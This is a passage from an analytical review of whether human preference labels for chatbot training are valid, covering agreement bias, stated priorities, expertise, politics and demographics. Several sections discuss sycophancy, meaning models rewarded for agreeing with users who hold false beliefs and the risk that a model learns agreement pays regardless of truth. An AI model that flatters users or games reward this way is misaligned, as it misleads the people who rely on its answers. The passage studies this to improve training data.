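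The regression is less suited to testing whether agreement matters more than truthfulness, because its prior shrinks weights most for features that rarely differ between responses. If the responses differed in agreement in half the pairs and in truthfulness in a fifth, the prior would reduce agreement's weight by about 0.05 and truthfulness's by about 0.13. A weight of 0.24 is enough to produce the 6-point effect, so the difference in shrinkage could easily change which feature has the larger weight.

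Another difficulty is that GPT-4 had to decide which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which call for different treatment. If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas, a good annotator should choose a response without meat because it agrees better with the user's preference. The weight on agreement combines cases like this with cases in which the user believes something false.

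In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues looked only at false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, wrote a message from a user stating it. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of responses, choosing between one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

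The test was deliberately difficult. The agreeing response was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. They also weren't the people who held the beliefs, so they had little reason to feel flattered. When they chose the agreeing response, they had probably failed to recognize the mistake.

The researchers gave similar choices to the preference model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same human labels. It preferred the agreeing response to a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, though it still chose agreement 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Since both kinds of correction were true, much of the apparent preference for agreement in the first comparison was a preference for fuller answers.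 A regression on human labels that omits completeness could overstate people's preference for agreement in the same way.

### Valid and invalid claims

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) separates the cases that a single measure of agreement combines. The researchers, who worked at Meta, sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compare four responses at a time. Two of the paper's co-authors, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, helped create that dataset.

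Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim. It classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It also placed each response on a scale from 0, for a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, for explicit validation. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the one it beat:

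| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margin is the percentage in the "more agreeable" column minus the percentage in the "less agreeable" column. It isn't a regression coefficient, because it doesn't hold length, correctness or anything else constant. It also depends on how many responses are equally agreeable. HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties, as the last column shows.

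Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and that their results count against the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter people. Their figure for HH-RLHF is nevertheless close to the earlier one. Agreement won 59% of the time with nothing else held constant, compared with at most about 56% in the regression with many other features. The main advance is the breakdown by type of claim:

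| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Theory predicts positive margins for valid claims and negative margins for invalid ones. All six margins for valid claims are positive, but only Community Alignment has a negative margin for invalid claims. In HH-RLHF, the margin for moral claims falls from 14.7 for contested claims to 3.4 for invalid ones, so the annotators seem to have considered validity to some extent. In Chatbot Arena, the same margin rises slightly, from 19.6 to 23.4.

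Chatbot Arena voters judge responses to messages they wrote themselves. A voter who makes an invalid claim about a quarrel with a friend probably believes it, and would see an agreeing response as correct. HH-RLHF annotators played the part of a user, which may have made it easier for them to accept a correction. This would explain the difference between the datasets without supposing that Arena voters knowingly prefer flattery, though it wouldn't make their votes any better as training data.

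Small samples may account for some of the pattern. The breakdown includes any group of more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on 100 would have a standard error of about 5 to 7 points. At that size, the Arena margin of 23.4 would still be clearly positive, but it might not really be larger than the margin for valid claims. The true margin for Community Alignment, measured at −2.3, could easily be zero. The published breakdown also omits invalid factual claims, which would provide the clearest test.

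The results depend on a language model's judgment of which claims are valid, and that judgment is especially debatable for moral claims. The researchers' grading method matched human labels for 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99. Two other language models gave overall margins in the same direction, and Community Alignment's was again the smallest.

Annotators should be more careful about agreement when a mistake would do more harm, but the results here are also mixed. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, while in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. The rise isn't necessarily a failure, because these figures combine valid and invalid claims, and high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena might have been valid more often.

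Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that labels can reward agreement for good reasons and still be risky to train on. If most users in a dataset are right, a model might learn that agreement earns a reward without learning that the reward depends on the user being right.

### Letting the sign depend on whether the user is right

A regression can test the prediction about agreement if it gives agreement a different weight for valid and invalid claims. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

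1 / (1 + exp(−(β·(x_A − x_B) + γ(g_A − g_B) + δv(g_A − g_B))))

Here g is how much a response agrees with the user, v is 1 if the user's claim is valid and 0 if not, and x contains the other features, such as length and completeness. The interaction term, v times the difference in agreement, makes the weight on agreement γ when the user is wrong and γ + δ when the user is right. In theory, γ should be negative and γ + δ should be positive. Validity has no separate weight because it is the same for both responses, which answer the same claim, and so cancels, as annotator traits do.

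The sensible annotators in an earlier example chose the agreeing response 80% of the time when the user was right and 20% of the time when the user was wrong. Suppose a second group likes agreement for its own sake and chooses the agreeing response 62% of the time in either case. If users are right in 70% of conversations, both groups choose the agreeing response 62% of the time overall. A regression with a single coefficient can't tell them apart, but the interaction term can:

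| Annotators | Single coefficient | Weight when the user is wrong (γ) | Weight when the user is right (γ + δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take account of validity | 0.49 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Like agreement for its own sake | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If users were right half the time, the single coefficient for the sensible annotators would be zero, so they would appear to ignore agreement with the user even though it strongly affects their choices.

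The interaction is harder to estimate than the single coefficient because invalid claims may be rare. With 200 pairs in which the user is wrong and one response agrees more than the other, γ has a standard error of about 0.14. A dataset with thousands of labels could still be too small to show a moderate dislike of inappropriate agreement.

Errors in recording validity distort the estimate of γ more when few claims are invalid. Suppose 10% of claims are invalid and the grader classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 claims, it would label 180 as invalid, but 90 of those would be valid. The sensible annotators would then choose the agreeing response half the time in the "invalid" group, and the estimate of γ would be zero instead of −1.39. The Meta study's grader may be better than this at identifying invalid claims, but the fact that it matches human labels about 92% of the time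 overall doesn't rule the problem out.

Contested claims need their own weight, with no expected sign unless the researcher can say what a good response would do. The regression should also include length and completeness. Agreeing with a user takes one word and explaining why they are wrong takes several sentences, so a preference for full explanations could look like a preference for disagreement. If a bare correction were compared with a detailed endorsement, it would look like a preference for agreement.

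An extension of the misconceptions experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could match each false belief with a true one of similar difficulty, then write an agreeing and a disagreeing response to each, equal in length and amount of explanation. They would know which beliefs were true and could include as many false ones as they needed. If annotators chose the agreeing response equally often for true and false beliefs, the labels would fail the test, even if annotators showed no preference for agreement on average.

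## Annotators' traits and stated priorities

Economists test a survey's validity by checking whether answers vary as theory predicts with respondents' income and attitudes, as well as with price and scope. Preference labels allow a similar test, using annotators' traits and what they say they want from a chatbot. An annotator's traits are the same for both responses in a comparison, so they affect the choice only if they change the weight given to a response feature. The regression therefore has to test interactions between traits and features. People who say an attribute matters more to them should give it more weight when they rate responses.

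This expectation applies even to matters of taste, because it doesn't depend on what people ought to want. An annotator who calls creativity very important should reward inventive poems more than one who doesn't, even though nobody can say whether readers should prefer such poems. If they don't, the error may be in the statement about creativity rather than in the label, since people have limited insight into how they make judgments.

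### What PRISM participants rewarded

In a working paper from October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with what they rewarded. They used PRISM, whose participants had filled in a survey before talking to any chatbot. According to Kirk and colleagues, participants used the survey to write a short account of how an AI system should behave and to rate the importance of attributes such as being factual, safe or creative on sliders from 0 to 100.

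The analysis covers 29,347 replies to opening messages, which 1,396 people rated in 7,978 conversations with 21 chatbots. The regression, described earlier, has a constant for each conversation and for each chatbot. These are some of the weights:

| Response feature | How the researchers measured it | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the number of words | 5.56 |
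| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the participant's message | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with a list item, heading or bold text | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | 1.58 |
| Praise | Phrases such as "great question" | 0.09 |
| Caution | Phrases such as "be careful" | 0.05 |
| Information | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
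| Refusal | Phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Relevance and coherence had the expected positive coefficients. Refusing a reasonable request should count against a reply, and the penalty for refusal was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people have more reason to accept a refusal. Stock compliments had almost no weight. Caution also had almost none on average, although people may have welcomed it in some conversations and disliked it in others.

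Length has by far the largest weight, but this is only weak evidence of a problem. The median reply was 57 words, and a length limit cut off 12.9% of replies mid-sentence, so a longer reply probably often contained something people needed. The weight on length also rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in the length of the participant's message, which makes sense if longer questions tend to need longer answers.

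The regression doesn't measure correctness. Its nearest substitute is a count of numbers and capitalized words, and a false answer can contain as many of those as a true one. The study therefore can't show whether people who say they value facts prefer correct answers.

### Three measures of the same attributes

Most participants rated nearly everything as important. The average rating was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factual information, and only one of the seven attributes analyzed, reflecting the participant's own values, averaged below 60. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated relative priorities by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings, then dividing by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. If someone's ratings have an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 90 for creativity becomes a priority of 1.

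The regression then lets the weight on an attribute vary between people:

weight = β + γ × priority

Theory predicts that γ is positive. For helpfulness, which the researchers measured by the reply's relevance to the message, γ was 0.69. A participant with a priority of 1 would therefore give 0.69 points more for each standard deviation of relevance than a participant with a priority of 0. This was the largest of the seven estimates, but its standard error was 0.30 and it was not significant after correcting for tests of seven attributes. The seven estimates averaged 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08.

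This looks like a failed test. But Chen and colleagues also measured the attributes in two other ways, and the result changed:

| Measure | What it means for creativity | Average γ, each measure alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Variety of vocabulary in the reply | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fitted combination | Sum of all twelve text features, weighted by how well each predicts the creativity people perceived | 0.42 | 0.33 |
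| Chatbot profile | Average creativity that other participants perceived in replies from the same chatbot | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The perceptions come from ratings that participants gave their chosen first reply on all seven attributes after each conversation. To keep people's own perceptions out of the test, the researchers built the combinations and profiles from a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half. They also removed the part of each perception that the rater's priorities predicted, since someone who values creativity might be more likely to see it in a reply.

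Both perception-based averages were clearly positive when estimated alone. With all three measures in the same regression, the profiles' average was 0.85 higher than the text proxies', a difference of more than three standard errors. The fitted combinations fell between the two, but after correction they did not differ significantly from either.

### When a failed test is the measure's fault

A text proxy can fail the test even if participants act on their priorities, because it may not measure the attribute they had in mind. Chen and colleagues checked how strongly each proxy was associated with participants' perception of the corresponding attribute, holding the other features constant. The standardized association was 0.09 for coherence, 0.08 for the presentation of different viewpoints, and between −0.01 and 0.02 for the other five attributes. Participants perceived longer replies as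 more factual, but perceived replies with more numbers and capitalized words as hardly more factual.

A poor measure shrinks an interaction in the same way that errors in recorded income shrink the coefficient on income. Suppose that the true γ for a perceived attribute is 0.93, and that the text proxy has a correlation of 0.1 with the perception. If both have a standard deviation of one, a regression on the proxy should find a γ of about

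0.1 × 0.93 ≈ 0.09

With a standard error of 0.08, an effect this small would be significant only about one time in five. A null result is therefore expected both if people ignored their priorities and if they followed them but the proxies were bad, so it provides very little evidence about the labels.

The positive result for the chatbot profiles is more informative, but it has weaknesses that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They planned the test with text proxies, included the profiles as a secondary check, and added the comparison of all three measures later. Each profile also averages many people's perceptions, which removes much of the noise. This averaging may explain the profiles' advantage over the fitted combinations, since the combinations predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12.

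Each profile describes a chatbot rather than a particular reply, so the result shows that people who prioritize creativity give relatively high ratings to chatbots that others find creative, but not that they noticed creativity in the reply they were rating. The profiles also leave out each chatbot's less successful replies, because participants described only replies they had chosen.

The seven profiles are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92. A chatbot that seems factual usually seems creative and helpful too, so the profiles might measure little more than general quality. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The average γ then fell to −0.06, which is good evidence that the match between priority and attribute matters.

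When the researchers removed the common part of the profiles instead, the average γ fell to 0.29 (standard error 0.08). Most of this drop may reflect a change of scale. If profiles correlate at 0.92, the part specific to one attribute has about 28% of the profile's standard deviation, and 28% of the original 0.93 is 0.26. If the researchers rescaled that part to a standard deviation of one, one would expect a γ near 0.29 even if general quality had contributed nothing to the original result.

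The labels probably pass this test on the sign of the effect, but the effect is small. Even 0.93 points is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation, and it is only a sixth of the average weight on length.

### Requests for shorter answers

The sliders didn't ask about length, but some participants brought it up in their written feedback. Chen and colleagues searched the feedback with a set of rules and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. For each conversation, they calculated the share of the participant's earlier conversations that had requests for shorter answers, minus the share that had requests for longer ones.

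A one-standard-deviation increase in this net share of requests predicted a 0.68-point lower weight on length in later ratings. Someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation would give length 3.50 points less weight than someone who had asked for neither shorter nor longer answers. Since the average weight is 5.56, even the person who always asked for shorter answers would apparently still rate longer replies higher.

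The attitude that best predicted willingness to pay for Rottumeroog had a similar weakness as evidence, because it closely resembled the valuation question. Asking for shorter answers and giving length less weight are also closely related. But this comparison is between a request and a later rating of different text, so the relationship is harder to explain as two similar answers to two similar questions.

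Puzzlingly, requests that participants made in the same conversation, after giving the ratings, had no detectable association with the weight on length. Perhaps people who chose the longest reply were more likely to get one that was too long, which hid the effect. The rules used to detect requests also missed about four in five of them, and about a quarter of their detections were false. Such errors usually weaken an association, although they can exaggerate it in any one study.

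Participants also rated how much each attribute had mattered in their choice of reply. These ratings had a standardized association of 0.55 with perceived performance on the same attribute, but only 0.03 with the text proxy. The stronger association suggests that participants answered consistently, but it adds little evidence about what influenced their choices, because each person gave both answers at the same time and may have worked out the reason after choosing.

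### Expertise

Expert annotators should give more weight to correctness, at least for questions in their field. A good test of this needs responses with known errors and a reliable way to identify experts, and identifying experts can be as hard as obtaining the responses.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) covers a different labeling task, deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, about the same as those who hadn't (69.0%). A group of local students with relevant expertise scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The study's explanation for the crowdworkers' results is that the recruitment platform's question about "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

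The crowdworkers' result is therefore better evidence about the question than about expertise. The students' higher score isn't conclusive either, because they may have been more careful than the crowdworkers. To separate knowledge from care, a researcher could give both groups some easy items that require attention but no linguistics.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested a prediction, made in advance, that coders with more political knowledge would agree more often with a human reference. On its own, knowledge had a coefficient of 0.063 (standard error 0.037). When the regression included the other traits and a separate constant for each of 15 labeling tasks, the coefficient fell to 0.020 (standard error 0.044). It could have fallen because better-informed people happened to work on easier tasks. The second estimate is consistent with no effect, but also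 with an effect as large as the first estimate.

The closest evidence for preference labels is the difference, described earlier, in how researchers and the public respond to citations, but that difference may have other causes.

### Political outlook

Demographic and political traits are a weaker basis for predictions than stated priorities, because they don't reveal what a person wants. A conservative may want a chatbot to defend conservative views, to present both sides or to stay out of politics. On many questions, theory predicts that the trait has no effect. Whatever their politics, people who know the capital of Australia should prefer the answer "Canberra" by about the same margin.

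People may resist a fact-check that suits the other political side. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares fact-checking notes written by language models and by people on the social network X, using a regression with an interaction between authorship and the rater's political leaning. Raters on the left, in the middle and on the right all rated the language models' notes more favorably on average, but the ratings don't show whether those notes were more accurate.

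On questions about values, a person's position should affect how they rate responses. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, studied 20 disputed American policies, such as gun control and school vouchers. They recruited 7,434 people, who each gave their position on four issues and rated one response on each. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to write some responses from each side's perspective and some balanced responses that presented both. Five chatbots wrote other responses without such instructions. The researchers kept all the responses short and removed most formatting, so length and formatting can't explain much of the result.

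Participants stated how far they approved of a response on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1:

| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side preferred, by 0.27, the response that agreed with it. If a regression left out the interaction between a participant's side and the response's perspective, these preferences would cancel out, so both perspectives would seem about equally popular and both sides about equally generous.

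People were asked only whether they approved of a response, so approving of one because they agreed with it isn't a failure of theoretical validity. The fairness ratings are more troubling, because a balanced response should seem fairer than one that presents a single side's arguments as facts. On average, people were no more likely to call the balanced response fair than the one-sided response that matched their views, and agreement that the balanced response was fair was up to 2% lower.

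All the ratings were strongly correlated, and Stray and colleagues concluded that they measure one underlying kind of approval. This is convenient for studying approval, but it also suggests that when developers ask annotators to label political fairness, the labels may mostly record whether a response took the annotator's side.

### Gender, age and ethnicity

The expected signs are less clear for other demographic traits. Women might notice sexism that men miss, or they might judge the same text much as men do, and a researcher could defend either result afterwards. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, judging qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. The responses came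 from an older uncensored model, which was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on it than liberals did. These percentages are presumably changes in odds, given the type of regression. If 40% of women chose "agree" or higher for toxicity, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men did. If 40% of White participants chose "agree" or higher for emotional awareness, about 49% of Black participants would have.

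These differences matter for an average toxicity score, but they don't show that the groups would choose different responses. If men rated every response as slightly less toxic than women did, both groups would still agree on which of two responses was more toxic. Testing for disagreement would require an interaction term between gender and some property of the responses, such as whether they express a stereotype.

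Ali and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced somewhat less toxic text than models trained on men's. The result was similar across seven types of model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people, so the similarity doesn't show whether another sample of men and women would differ in the same way.

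By contrast, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women in which tweets they labeled sexist. But Black annotators' odds of applying the label were 5.5 times those of White annotators. If White annotators labeled 30% of a set of tweets as sexist, Black annotators would label about 70%. Even so, the labels depended more on the tweets themselves than on who labeled them.

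The results for gender may be inconsistent because the texts and questions differed. The inconsistency also shows how hard it is to predict the sign of a demographic trait's effect, even when the content is about that trait.

Annotators' traits are also correlated with each other. Among the 100 people whose harm ratings Li and colleagues collected, conservatives tended to consider religion more important (an absolute correlation of 0.45). If a regression leaves out religion, its coefficient on political outlook may therefore reflect religion. Including both traits makes the estimates less precise.

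Ties are an exception to the rule that annotators' traits matter only through interactions with response features. Annotators set their own threshold for calling two responses equal, so some groups may call more ties regardless of the responses. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares tie rates across US groups defined by any two of age, politics and ethnicity. In every group, the rate was within 2 percentage points of the rate predicted by adding the two traits' separate effects. The smallest groups had about 170 observations, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

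### Too few labels per person

All this research is limited mainly by how few labels most people provide. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations, while participants rated four responses each in the political approval study and five each in the toxicity study. A regression can still estimate an average interaction by pooling many people's labels, but it can't reliably estimate what any one person rewards.

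Chen and colleagues found that people seem to differ. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, all else being equal. But when the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average.

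The researchers' simulations show that this near-zero correlation is compatible with stable preferences. If people differ as much as the researchers had estimated, the correlation for length should still be only about 0.04, because data from three conversations are so noisy. Some of the noise comes from people contradicting themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, found annotators giving very different scores to identical replies. The rest comes from aspects of the replies that the twelve features don't capture.

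Lack of data also explains why personal information can make predictions worse. Adding demographic traits and experience with AI to the PRISM regression lowered its accuracy from 65.8% by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85). Demographics may still have an influence. Suppose a trait really changes a weight by 0.1, but the estimate of that change has a standard error of 0.36. Ignoring the trait gives a squared error of 0.01 in that weight, while using the estimate gives an average squared error of 0.13.

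Other kinds of personal information helped very little. Adding the requests in a person's other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 points, the only improvement among the twelve comparisons whose interval excluded zero. The more flexible model mentioned earlier gained 1.1 points without any personal information. A developer who wants better predictions from a dataset like PRISM should therefore probably improve the general model before tailoring it to individuals.

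A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many labels would be enough. If a set of conversations has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the weight on length, r is about 0.044 with three conversations. A reliability of 0.5 would take about 22 times as many, or more than 60 conversations per person, and 0.8 would take about 250. This assumes that people's preferences stay the same and that they don't get tired. Few volunteers would do so much, but paid annotators may label hundreds of pairs. A company that asked them about their priorities before they started, and recorded who labeled what, could run a much stronger test than any of these studies.
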